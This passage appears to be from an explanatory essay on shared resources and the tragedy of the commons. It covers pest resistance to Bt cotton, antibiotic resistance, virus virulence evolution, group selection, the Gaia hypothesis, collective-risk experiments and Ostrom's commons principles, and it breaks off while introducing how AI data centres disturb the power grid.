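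The timing matches the rough threshold of 23 per cent, but this may be partly luck, because the threshold comes from Arizona insects. In the laboratory, a resistant Chinese strain survived on ordinary bolls about as well as a susceptible one, although it may have had other disadvantages. Chinese Bt cotton was also less deadly, with up to 11 per cent of susceptible larvae surviving on it late in the season. Wan, Xu and colleagues used a more detailed model and still concluded that the mixed seed could account for the decline.

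Farmers adopted the mixture "voluntarily and unknowingly", according to Tabashnik and Carrière (2019) in *Global Patterns of Resistance to Bt Crops Highlighting Pink Bollworm*. It cost less and tended to yield more than the parent plants, so farmers gave up nothing in the short run. In the University of Arizona's *Reversing pest resistance to biotech cotton* (2017), Tabashnik called it "a market-driven choice for immediate advantages". The ordinary plants also suffered less damage than they would have without Bt cotton nearby. Bt cotton had reduced the number of larvae on ordinary cotton in the region by 95 per cent, according to Wan, Huang and colleagues (2012) in *The Halo Effect*.

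The Chinese case shows that users can preserve a shared resource without foresight or enforcement when the harmless choice is also the profitable one. But nothing in the seed market ensured that the harmless seed would be profitable. Equally cheap seed that grew only toxin-producing plants would have attracted the same farmers and removed the refuge.

### How much the rules explain

Tabashnik described the contrast between India and the United States to Courthouse News as "same pest, same crop, same Bt proteins, but very different outcomes." Fabrick and colleagues concluded that management made the difference. They compared resistant insects from India, the United States and China to test whether Indian bollworms had instead evolved resistance because they had more genetic variation, since the species probably originated in or near India. Mutations in the same genes caused resistance in insects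 from all three countries, so the American and Chinese populations were also capable of evolving it.

However, management includes more than refuges. Arizona's Bt cotton killed nearly all susceptible larvae, while the Indian and Chinese varieties let some survive. Indian farmers also grow first-generation hybrids, whose bolls contain some seeds with the toxins and some without. Mahesh and Muralimohan (2022), in *Segregation of Cry Genes in the Seeds Produced by F1 Bollgard® II*, found that this mixture varies between hybrids and suggest that it exposes caterpillars to sublethal doses, which could speed up resistance. Refuges would therefore probably have delayed resistance less in India than they did in Arizona.

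American regulation has not always succeeded either. When Australia introduced cotton with one toxin, farmers had to keep 70 per cent of the crop as a refuge. In 2004 they switched completely to a two-toxin variety, and Tabashnik reports that the two main target species stayed susceptible to both toxins. The United States allowed refuges as small as 4 per cent against a related species, the corn earworm, which was resistant to the first toxin by 2002. American farmers then grew one-toxin and two-toxin cotton side by side for eight years, which gave the insects a chance to overcome the toxins one at a time, and the earworm is now resistant to both. The comparison is imperfect because the species differ, but it makes it hard to attribute Arizona's success to a wealthy country's regulators alone.

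Tabashnik counts 30 cases of practical resistance worldwide, each involving one pest, one toxin and one country. He calls resistance practical when more than half the insects in a population are resistant and the crop is less well protected as a result.

### Antibiotics as a commons

Antibiotic resistance kills far more people. The most comprehensive estimates come from *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024), a Lancet study of 204 countries. Drug-resistant infections played a part in 4.71 million deaths in 2021, according to the study as cited in *Synergistic potential of probiotics and bacteriophages in combating multidrug-resistant microbial infections*. About 1.14 million of those people would have survived if the usual drugs had worked against their infections.

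*The Global Impact of Bacterial Antimicrobial Resistance* reports a forecast of more than 8.2 million deaths in 2050 by the broader measure. Deaths among children under five have more than halved since 1990, mainly because fewer of them get severe infections, while deaths among people over 70 have risen by 80 per cent. The growing number of old people therefore accounts for part of the forecast increase, so the increase is not purely a measure of overuse.

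Suppose an antibiotic would give a patient with a mild infection $20 worth of relief but do $100 worth of damage by promoting resistance, spread evenly over a country of 10 million people. The patient bears a thousandth of a cent of that damage. A doctor who cares equally about all 2,000 of their patients should count 2 cents of damage against the $20. So even a conscientious doctor who knows the full cost will prescribe the drug, unless they also count the interests of strangers.

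In reality the damage is less evenly spread. An antibiotic can leave resistant bacteria in the patient's gut, and in a hospital those bacteria can infect another patient on the ward. A hospital therefore bears more of the damage from its own prescriptions than a family doctor does, and has a stronger reason to restrict them.

### Farm restrictions in Denmark and the European Union

Farmers used to add small doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster. One of these drugs, avoparcin, is closely related to vancomycin, which hospitals keep for serious infections, and bacteria that resist one usually resist the other. Denmark banned avoparcin in 1995 and another growth promoter, virginiamycin, in 1998. Danish pig and poultry producers then agreed to give up the rest, and did so by the end of 1999. The European Union banned the last antibiotic growth promoters in 2006.

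In 2001, Frank Aarestrup and colleagues reported that the share of *Enterococcus faecium* samples from Danish chickens resistant to avoparcin and vancomycin fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 6 per cent in 2000. *E. faecium* is a gut bacterium that can infect hospital patients.

In pigs, resistance to avoparcin stayed at about 20 per cent for years after the ban. The gene for this resistance was linked to a gene for resistance to tylosin, which pig farmers were still using, so each dose of tylosin favoured bacteria that resisted both drugs. After farmers cut their use of tylosin in 1998 and 1999, resistance to avoparcin also fell, to 6 per cent.

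Danish pig production grew between 1992 and 2008 despite the restrictions. Vets prescribed more antibiotics for sick piglets after the ban, but the total used per kilogram of pig still fell by more than half over the same period. Sales of antibiotics for farm animals in 25 European countries fell by about half between 2011 and 2022, according to the European Medicines Agency. Since 2022, EU rules have prohibited the routine use of antibiotics to make up for poor hygiene or crowded conditions.

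Lower resistance on farms does not guarantee lower resistance in hospitals. Vancomycin-resistant enterococci rose sharply among Danish hospital patients in the 2010s, long after the country's farms had stopped using avoparcin, as resistant strains spread from patient to patient.

### Where resistance did not fall

Restricting prescriptions for people has had mixed results. Finnish doctors cut their use of erythromycin and related drugs in the early 1990s, and resistance among the streptococci that cause sore throats fell from 16.5 per cent in 1992 to 8.6 per cent in 1996. In Britain, prescriptions of sulphonamides fell from 320,000 in 1991 to 7,000 in 1999, but Virve Enne and colleagues found that resistance to these drugs in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* rose from 40 per cent to 46 per cent at a London hospital. When doctors in the Swedish county of Kronoberg reduced their use of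 trimethoprim by 85 per cent for two years, resistance hardly changed.

Resistance in bollworms declined in China after susceptible insects regained enough ordinary cotton. In the Arizona experiments, resistant insects did less than half as well without the toxin, which may explain why such a decline is possible. Resistant bacteria often have a much smaller handicap, and further mutations can remove it. Their resistance genes may also be linked to others that doctors or farmers continue to select for, as in the Danish pigs. Under these conditions, using less of a drug can still slow the spread of new resistance, but it may not restore the susceptibility already lost.

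## Viruses that evolve to spare their hosts

Refuges and prescribing rules depend on people who can foresee resistance. Viruses have no foresight, but some evolve to use their hosts more slowly. The strain that uses up its hosts fastest should displace the others and then run out of the living cells it needs to reproduce, like the consumers in the models of evolutionary suicide. Whether slower use evolves instead depends largely on how the virus moves from one group of hosts to another.

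### The T4 experiment

In 2006, Benjamin Kerr, Claudia Neuhauser, Brendan Bohannan and Antony Dean tested this with the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and T4, a virus that multiplies inside a bacterial cell and then bursts it. They kept both in a large network of small wells and regularly diluted every culture into fresh medium. When T4 reached a well, it usually killed all the bacteria there. Each dilution then removed some of the remaining viruses, and they disappeared unless some first reached a well that still had bacteria. Bacteria from elsewhere could then recolonise the empty well.

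A robot moved small samples between wells, only to neighbouring wells in some networks and to any well in others. When samples could go to any well, the viruses evolved to be better competitors, and they displaced the viruses from the other networks when the two shared a supply of bacteria. When samples moved only to neighbouring wells, the viruses evolved to be more productive, meaning they produced more viruses when they had the bacteria to themselves.

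*Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens*, a 2010 follow-up, traced the greedy behaviour to mutations in a single gene, *rI*. Normal T4 delays bursting a cell when more viruses attack the cell, and uses the extra time to make more copies of itself. Viruses with a faulty *rI* gene burst the cell sooner, so they produce fewer offspring, but those offspring reach the remaining bacteria first. The paper found that these mutations were enough to explain why the better competitors were less productive.

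Greedy viruses therefore won whenever they shared a well with restrained ones. When samples could move to any well, greedy viruses kept reaching wells that held restrained viruses. When samples could move only to neighbouring wells, greedy viruses mostly reached wells where their relatives had already killed the bacteria.

### Winning in every patch but losing overall

A type of virus can outcompete another in every patch of hosts they share and still become rarer overall. For example, suppose two viruses settle in each patch, and new viruses leave the patch until its hosts are gone.

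| Viruses that settle in the patch | Days the patch lasts | Restrained viruses sent out | Greedy viruses sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two restrained | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| One of each | 3.5 | 10 | 60 |
| Two greedy | 3 | 0 | 60 |

In a mixed patch, the greedy type leaves six times as many offspring as the restrained type. If equal numbers of each type mix freely and settle 100 patches, about 25 patches get two restrained viruses, 50 get one of each and 25 get two greedy ones. The patches then send out 3,000 restrained viruses and 4,500 greedy ones, so the restrained share falls from 50 to 40 per cent. After another round of free mixing, it falls to 29 per cent.

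If the viruses move only short distances, most settle beside their own kind. Suppose 45 patches get two restrained viruses, 10 get one of each and 45 get two greedy ones. The patches now send out 4,600 restrained viruses and 3,300 greedy ones, so the restrained share rises from 50 to 58 per cent, even though the greedy type still produces more viruses in all ten mixed patches. With these numbers, the restrained share increases as long as no more than 28 of the 100 patches are mixed.

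The result needs many patches, so that some can fail while others survive. It also needs some but limited movement between patches, so that the survivors can refill the empty ones. Too much movement lets greedy types in everywhere and makes the patches rise and fall together, which raises the risk that all of them fail at once.

Overuse must also harm the patch where it happens. *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, by Nahum, Harding and Kerr, showed this with three strains of *E. coli*. One strain makes a toxin that kills the sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant strain, which outgrows the toxin producer. If a patch of resistant bacteria grows too fast, it displaces the toxin producers next to it. The sensitive strain, which those producers had kept away, then displaces the resistant bacteria.

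After 18 days, the resistant strain competed least well in communities where all three strains were present and samples moved only between adjacent wells. It became a stronger competitor when samples could move to any well. It also became stronger when it lived alone with only local movement, because no other strain was there to put fast growers at a disadvantage. Dividing a population also slows the spread of any new mutant, which could look like restraint. In simulations by Nahum and colleagues, this explained only part of the effect.

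Dividing a population into patches does not always favour viruses that kill more slowly. In *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations*, Leggett, Wild and colleagues (2017) compared strains of a virus that infects *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. The fast strains burst a cell after about 29 minutes and the slow strains after about 37, but the fast strains spread less well to new cells. When hosts were scarce, the fast strains won whether or not they shared a well with slow ones. Slower killing evolved only when hosts were more plentiful and each well began with a single strain.

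Leggett and colleagues conclude that a virus that spreads poorly can conserve its local supply of hosts even if it kills quickly. This result is partly due to their choice of existing strains in which fast killing and poor spread went together. They also pooled the viruses from all the wells at every transfer, so the experiment did not test the effect of local movement, which had favoured restraint in T4.

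### Myxoma virus in rabbits

For a virus that infects animals, each host is a patch, and the virus has to leave before the host dies or recovers. Australia released myxoma virus in 1950 to control European rabbits. The virus causes only a mild skin growth in the South American tapeti, its natural host, but the released strain killed an estimated 99.8 per cent of infected European rabbits. It cut rabbit numbers by more than 90 per cent, according to *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*.

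Within two years, slightly weaker strains had become the most common in the wild, even though people were still releasing virulent virus. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that these weaker strains still killed 90 to 99 per cent of infected rabbits. Most of the moderately weakened strains that replaced the original killed 70 to 95 per cent, according to *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain*.

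*Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* explains why virulence did not fall much further. Mosquitoes carry the virus from the sores of one rabbit to the next, so a rabbit that lives longer infects more of them. But the immune system can control a very mild strain. Suppose the original strain infects 12 mosquitoes a day and kills the rabbit in 10 days, for a total of 120. A weaker strain that infects 10 a day for 20 days infects 200, and a very mild one that infects 3 a day for 15 days infects only 45. Selection favours the strain that infects 200, even if it kills nearly every rabbit that catches it.

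Rabbits also evolved resistance. Researchers caught wild rabbits after each yearly outbreak and infected them with one standard strain, and a smaller share died each time. Resistant rabbits can control a virus that would once have lasted for weeks, so a harsher virus may now spread best. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* describes viruses from the 1990s that caused a lethal collapse of the immune system in laboratory rabbits, some of which killed faster than the strain released in 1950. Laboratory rabbits had not gone through these outbreaks, so the tests show how the virus changed, apart from any change in wild rabbits. The virus was most likely adapting to the rabbits' growing resistance.

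A different strain, released in France, spread across Europe, where weaker viruses also replaced it and rabbits became more resistant. On both continents, selection favoured whatever level of harm spread the virus best. In Australia, that level probably rose as rabbits became better at surviving infection.

### The dispute over group selection

Biologists once used competition between groups to explain restraint throughout the animal kingdom. In *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962), the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their own numbers to avoid exhausting their food. He thought territories kept some animals from breeding, and that gatherings, such as flocks of starlings at dusk, let animals gauge how crowded they were. In his view, groups that bred without restraint would ruin their food supply and die out, and restrained groups would take their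 place.

George Williams criticized this reasoning in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). A bird that ignored the crowding and laid more eggs would leave more descendants than its restrained neighbours. Individual birds also breed and die much faster than flocks form and disappear, so selection within flocks should usually outweigh selection between them.

Many of Wynne-Edwards's examples also had simpler explanations. The ornithologist David Lack had argued that birds lay roughly the number of eggs that gives them the most surviving chicks, because more chicks would starve in a larger brood. A small clutch can therefore be in the parents' own interest. Williams added that a trait may benefit a group by accident. For example, deer are fast because predators catch the slow ones, and a fast herd is a by-product.

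John Maynard Smith tested the idea in 1964 with a model of mice living in haystacks. One fertilised female colonises each haystack, her descendants breed there for several generations, and then all the mice leave, mix and colonise new haystacks. Restrained mice could win, but only under narrow conditions. Kerr and colleagues created such conditions in the T4 experiment by keeping movement local and letting the populations in individual wells die out. Starlings move freely between flocks, and a flock seldom dies out as a unit, so the experiment does little to support Wynne-Edwards's account of birds.

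Biologists kept part of his idea in two forms. One is kin selection, which W. D. Hamilton set out in 1964. In kin selection, an act's effects on relatives also count, weighted by relatedness, which measures how much more likely they are than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. In the earlier example of ten users sharing an environment, the taker gains a net 1 and the other nine lose 18 in total, so selection opposes taking if the users' relatedness is above 1/18, or about 0.056. First cousins have a relatedness of 0.125, so even fairly distant relatives may be close enough. This assumes that relatives don't compete mainly with one another for places in the next generation. If they do, the taker's lead of 3 over its neighbours matters again.

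The other form, multilevel selection, weighs the advantage of greed within groups against the advantage of restraint between them, as in the example with 100 patches. *Social Bacteriophages* explains restrained viruses this way. Nahum and colleagues consider both forms useful for their bacteria, because local movement surrounds each cell with relatives and also makes patches differ from one another.

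### One planet

The atmosphere is a single patch shared by everything that breathes it. In the 1970s, James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis developed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life keeps the atmosphere in a state that suits it. Evolutionary biologists objected that the Earth has no offspring and no rival Earths to compete with. They also thought that any organism that spent resources maintaining the climate would lose out to organisms that benefited without contributing.

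In *The evolution of Gaia(s)*, Lenton (2025) answers the point about cheats by arguing that life changes the planet mainly through waste. Plants release oxygen because photosynthesis produces it, so a plant that stopped releasing it would gain nothing. But this doesn't explain why the effects of waste should be good for life.

One possible explanation is survivorship, since living systems that wreck their surroundings disappear. Suppose life on 500 planets has a 10 per cent chance of destroying itself in each period, and life on another 500 has a 1 per cent chance. After 50 periods, life survives on about 3 planets in the first group and 303 in the second. Nearly all the surviving planets are from the more stable group, but no planet has become more stable than it was at the start. People can only find themselves on a planet where life has survived, so the long history of life on Earth is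 weak evidence that life tends to keep its planet habitable.

*Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* reports that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process". Ordinary selection builds on its successes because survivors multiply and their offspring vary. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* sets out the objection that survival alone may only sort the initial variety, which shrinks with every loss.

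In *Darwinizing Gaia* (2025), Ford Doolittle, once a critic of the Gaia hypothesis, tries to get around this objection by treating all living things as one clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. The last common ancestor of life today probably had competitors, whose lines all died out. Its line may have lasted because its descendants shared a chemistry that let them eat one another and exchange genes. New branches keep forming within a clade, which replenishes its variety. A branch that spreads into many species and habitats is more likely to survive a disaster.

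Doolittle compares this to cells in a chemostat. If the temperature is constant, a cell whose descendants prefer different temperatures does worse than its neighbours. If the temperature fluctuates, its descendants may be the only survivors. Selection by persistence can therefore favour a property that selection between individuals opposes.

This argument explains why life is hard to wipe out better than it explains why life would protect its surroundings. A clade can persist while most of its species die, and even while some of its members poison the rest. Doolittle himself concludes only that humans are unlikely to drive all other species extinct, which still allows for enormous losses.

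Lenton relies on a different kind of persistence, in which one system goes through many states and stays longest in the stable ones. A gas molecule wandering at random between connected boxes spends most of its time in the largest box. Similarly, Lenton argues, many combinations of species can make up a rich and productive biosphere, so a changing biosphere will probably end up in such a state and leave it less often. In one model, communities that degrade their environment support fewer individuals, which makes them easier for new species to disrupt. The improvement needs some continuity, because a catastrophe that erased everything would restart the process. It is also only an average tendency, and some simulated biospheres die.

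A model in which microbes live in flasks of nutrients comes closest to the T4 experiment. In a single well-mixed flask, the microbes usually evolve to recycle nutrients, because those that can use what others leave behind grow best. Occasionally, a few microbes that exploit an unused resource change the environment so fast that everything dies. When several flasks are connected, communities that improve their conditions grow denser and spread into other flasks. Total extinction is least likely when the flasks mix at an intermediate rate, and adding more flasks lowers the risk further. Forests and lakes may resemble connected flasks, but carbon dioxide and oxygen spread through the whole atmosphere, so for these gases the Earth is closer to a single flask.

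### Gaia and Medea

The palaeontologist Peter Ward takes the opposite view in *The Medea Hypothesis* (2009), named after the mother in Greek myth who killed her children. He argues that life tends to make its planet less habitable. Early microbes filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life of the time and may also have removed the methane that kept the Earth warm. Ward says living things helped cause the "snowball Earth" episodes, when ice covered most or all of the planet. He also argues that bacteria in warm, stagnant seas released toxic hydrogen sulphide during several mass extinctions, including the worst one, about 252 million years ago. Living things also help bury carbon, which could eventually leave too little carbon dioxide for plants.

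Lenton accepts that life has sometimes destabilised the planet but sees improvement over Earth's history as a whole. Life became far more productive as photosynthesis and recycling evolved, and land plants later roughly doubled global productivity. Over roughly the past half-billion years, diversity has risen, background extinction rates have fallen and the carbon cycle appears to have become steadier. Lenton attributes the last three of the five great mass extinctions to volcanoes or a meteorite, but the spread of land plants may have contributed to the first two.

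The two accounts overlap, because Lenton and Ward could both be right about the cause of what happened 252 million years ago. Volcanic eruptions could have warmed the seas, which then allowed the bacteria to release their gas. Nobody knows whether life or something else set off the snowball episodes between about 720 and 635 million years ago. Lenton concedes that it is hard to tell whether the Earth has become more stable over its full history, because early rocks are missing and the rate of outside shocks has changed.

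Lenton therefore proposes looking for life on other planets. Stars grow brighter with age, so planets on the inner edge of the zone where water can stay liquid gradually become too hot. If life tends to stabilise its planet, astronomers should find more living planets near that edge than expected by chance, and perhaps some that would be too hot for life without it. If most biospheres die out early, living planets should be spread evenly across the zone. Earth is currently the only inhabited planet anyone can study.

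## Human groups facing a loss that would hit them all

No other atmosphere could replace ours, so selection between environments cannot protect it. Foresight and enforcement might, if its users know they will all lose together. Researchers have tested this by giving small groups real money that the members could lose jointly.

### A target that half the groups missed

In 2008, the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account and then saw what the others had paid. If the account reached €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they all lost their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group. They knew this probability from the start.

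A player who pays a fair share of €2 a round keeps €20 for certain if the others do the same.

| Chance of losing everything | Average outcome for a player who pays nothing in a group that fails | Groups that reached the target | Average amount collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 | €118 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 | €92 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 | €73 |

The groups facing a 10 per cent risk had little reason to pay, since paying nothing was worth €36 on average and paying a fair share was worth €20. At 50 per cent, the two choices are worth the same on average. At 90 per cent, success is worth five times as much as failure, yet half the groups failed, typically by a small margin. A near miss is the worst result, because the players give up about half their money and will probably lose the rest.

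The high risk itself gives players a reason to wait for someone else to pay. If one of the six pays nothing, the other five can still reach the target by paying €24 each. They would keep €16, four times what a player who pays nothing can expect if the group fails. A free rider can therefore hope that the others will make up the difference, but if several players think this way, nobody makes it up. Delay makes the problem worse. The six players can pay at most €24 a round between them, so a group that has paid nothing by halfway needs the maximum from everyone in every remaining round. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* models the same game, and in that model selection still favours late payments, especially when the risk is high.

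Later versions of the game varied how much money players started with and what they could tell one another. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), players started with between €20 and €60, and the poorer ones gave up a larger share. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when members could share how they felt and what they expected. The messages did not change the behavior of committed free riders, but they helped the more cooperative players keep contributing after the group had fallen behind.

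### Known and uncertain thresholds

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to collect. In 2012, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that uncertainty about this threshold made cooperation collapse, while uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then measured how much uncertainty a group can tolerate.

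Five hundred students played in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group, regardless of who bought it. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but the pledges were not binding.

Suppose the threshold is 150 and everyone knows it. If each player buys 15 chips, each spends €6 and gets back €7.50. A player who skips the five expensive chips while the other nine buy theirs saves €5 but loses €15, plus 25 cents in returns. So even a selfish player buys all 15 if the others do. If the others buy nothing, one player cannot reach 150 alone and does best to buy nothing too. Game theorists call this a coordination game. It has a good outcome and a bad one, and in either, no player can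 gain by being the only one to change, so the players mainly need to trust one another to choose the good one.

If the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip within that range raises the chance of safety by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to its buyer. With the 5-cent return, the buyer gets 20 cents for €1. The ten players together get €2, so the chip is worth buying for the group but not for the individual. As with the herdsman, each player bears only part of the damage, in this case a tenth.

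If the range is *w* chips wide, an expensive chip is worth €15/*w* + €0.05 to its buyer, which exceeds €1 only when *w* is below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg tested ranges both narrower and wider than this, always with an average threshold of 150.

| Threshold | Value of a €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
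| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 for certain, and the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | none | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | none | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | none, though one had a 7% chance | 18% |

Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 did not help any group avoid the loss. Better forecasts therefore help only if they bring the uncertainty below the dividing line. That line depends on how much players stand to lose. If each stood to lose €150, the same formula would put it at a range of about 158 chips. Groups facing a much larger loss might therefore cooperate despite much greater uncertainty.

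*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups facing even an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups facing none. However, *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) notes that when people are unsure how large a resource is, they tend to overestimate it and take too much.

Barrett and Dannenberg compare their game to the polar ice sheets, which may collapse at some carbon dioxide concentration between 350 and 550 parts per million. If that range is so wide that fear of crossing the threshold doesn't deter emissions, countries need some other penalty. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, an ozone-protection treaty that restricts trade with countries that don't join.

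Even a known threshold would not restrain players who only wanted to beat the others. With the threshold at 150, a player who skips the five expensive chips ends up €5 ahead of everyone else, even if the group then misses the target.

### Talk and fines in a laboratory commons

Fines and agreements are two ways to supply the missing penalty. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested them separately and together in *Covenants with and without a Sword*. Groups of eight students played repeated rounds in which each student divided 10 or 25 tokens between an outside job and a commons. The job paid 5 cents a token. A token in the commons paid 23 cents, minus a quarter of a cent for every token the group put there.

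The group earns the most when it puts 36 tokens in the commons, where they earn 14 cents each and bring in $3.24 more than the job would. If each player chooses what earns them the most given the others' choices, each puts in 8 tokens and the group's gain falls to $1.28. At 72 tokens, the gain disappears, as profit does in an open-access fishery.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom summarised the results of these experiments several years later. In the table, 100 per cent is the largest gain the group could make.

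| Condition | Gain with 10 tokens each | Gain with 25 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| No talk and no fines | 37% | −3% |
| Talk before every round | nearly 100% | 62% |
| Fines only | not tested | 39%, but no improvement after the cost of fining |
| One discussion, then fines | not tested | 85%, or 69% after the cost of fining |
| Fines that the group chose itself | not tested | 93% |

Ostrom (1998) reports in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* that, without communication, many players followed a simple rule of putting more into the commons if it had paid over 5 cents a token in the last round and less if it had not. Use therefore rose until returns collapsed, then fell and rose again. Peter Deadman later programmed artificial agents with similar rules, and they produced the same cycles.

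Players broke their agreements only 5 per cent of the time with 10 tokens each, and 13 per cent with 25, even though nobody enforced the promises. Game theory predicts that talk should change nothing under those conditions. Players could see that somebody had cheated but not who, and an angry remark to the whole group was often enough to stop the cheating.

The larger endowment makes cheating more profitable. Suppose the other seven players each put in 4.5 tokens, their equal share of the best total. A player who does the same earns about 41 cents more than the job would pay. A player with 10 tokens can raise that to 76 cents by putting in all 10, and one with 25 can raise it to about $1.03 by putting in 20.

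Participants had to pay a fee to fine another player. They fined one another, mostly for taking too much, even though standard theory predicts that nobody will pay for deterrence because it is a public good. But some who had been fined took revenge on players who had taken little, whom they suspected of fining them.

In the last condition, experienced players could choose a joint limit and their own level of fines. Four of the six groups did so and hardly ever broke their agreements. The two that declined reached 56 per cent of the possible gain, and their members broke agreements 42 per cent of the time. Because the groups chose whether to adopt fines, those that did may have been more cooperative to begin with.

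Other experiments also found that fines do little without an agreement. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, report that punishment alone did not increase cooperation. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes a computer game in which participants moved around a screen collecting tokens. Letting them talk produced a lasting increase in their harvests, but costly fines did not.

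### Herders on a virtual pasture

Most of these players were students who could win or lose a few tens of euros or dollars in an afternoon. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups played only one round for money, after five for practice, and the rules ensured that nobody would lose money overall. Such short games cannot test whether an agreement survives a drought or the arrival of new members. The small stakes could also bias the results in either direction. A promise is easy to keep when breaking it earns only 60 cents, but people might try harder to avoid a loss that would ruin them.

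In *Can Communities Govern Themselves?*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar game with herding households in Inner Mongolia, where overgrazing has damaged real pastures. The herders made repeated grazing decisions on a shared virtual pasture. Some could earn a bonus for grazing lightly, some faced a fine for grazing heavily, and some could talk and make voluntary pledges. All three groups conserved more grass than a control group, and none did significantly better than the others.

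Bonuses raised household income in the game by about 29 per cent but increased inequality and needed outside money. Fines lowered income. Letting herders talk raised income by about 10 per cent at no public cost, and 81 per cent of the herders who could talk chose to graze lightly. Only talk made herders more confident that others would cooperate. Liu and colleagues therefore expect its effect to outlast the effect of bonuses, which could end when the money does, but a game cannot confirm this. They also expect talk to work less well in divided communities.

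### A pasture that lasted and a fishery that did not

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) studied communities that had managed a shared resource themselves, some for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, families own their fields privately but share the high summer pastures. A rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows up the mountain than they can feed through the winter. Families grow most of their winter hay on their own land, so the rule limits their herds, and neighbours can easily check that they follow it. The official who fines offenders keeps part of the fine, and outsiders cannot gain grazing rights just by buying land.

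Fishermen in Mawelle, on the south coast of Sri Lanka, also had rules. They caught fish with large nets hauled from the beach, and a rota gave every net a fair turn at the best times and places. But the rota did not limit the number of nets, and each new net brought its owners a share of the turns. Villagers kept adding nets until there were far more than the fishery needed and most of the profit had gone. The government could have limited the number of nets, but political pressure kept officials from doing so.

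Ostrom drew eight design principles from cases like these. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked them against 77 cases from later research. They split three principles in two and, for each principle, counted only the cases that gave enough information about it.

| Principle | Present in successful cases | Present in failed cases |
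|---|---|---|
| Clear rules about who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Monitors check the resource and its users | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
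| Penalties that grow with the offence | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Government respects the users' right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Local bodies work within larger ones | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

The largest difference is whom the monitors answer to. Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal, drawing on a 2005 study. In one, each member household helped pay two guards, and the users supervised them. In the other, local authorities paid the guards and banned all harvesting, including the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had traditionally gathered. People largely ignored the ban, and overcutting was becoming a problem by the end of the study.

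Outside enforcement can fail for the same reason on a national scale. Ostrom describes governments that nationalised forests and fisheries but lacked the staff to guard them. The old local rules lost their legal force, and the resources became open to all.

The review cannot establish how much each principle contributed. Researchers who already had the principles in mind wrote many of the case studies, and communities that get on well may find it easier both to write good rules and to conserve their resource. The condition of a resource can also affect how a community manages it. A study of 95 community forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition, and the researchers concluded that villagers hire guards when a forest is already in trouble.

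Some critics also think the principles draw boundaries too sharply. Herders in the Sahel, for example, share overlapping grazing areas and negotiate access as the need arises. Ostrom herself argued that resources on a more global scale need larger bodies to regulate them, as well as separate local groups.

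## AI data centres and the power grid

A power grid has too many users to be managed by discussion among them, so grid operators and regulators set the rules. The grid is the shared environment that AI depends on most directly. In July 2024 and again in July 2026, a fault on a single power line in northern Virginia made data centres across the area disconnect from the grid at the same time. Each site disconnected to protect its own computers, but together they disturbed the supply that all of them use.

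### How protecting computers disturbs the grid

The current in North American grids alternates 60 times a second, a frequency of 60 hertz (Hz). To hold it there, operators must constantly match supply and demand. If lightning or a broken part short-circuits a line, the voltage nearby drops until automatic switches isolate the fault, typically within a few hundredths of a second. Most equipment stays connected and "rides through" the dip, according to *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026) from ERCOT, the company that runs most of the Texas grid.

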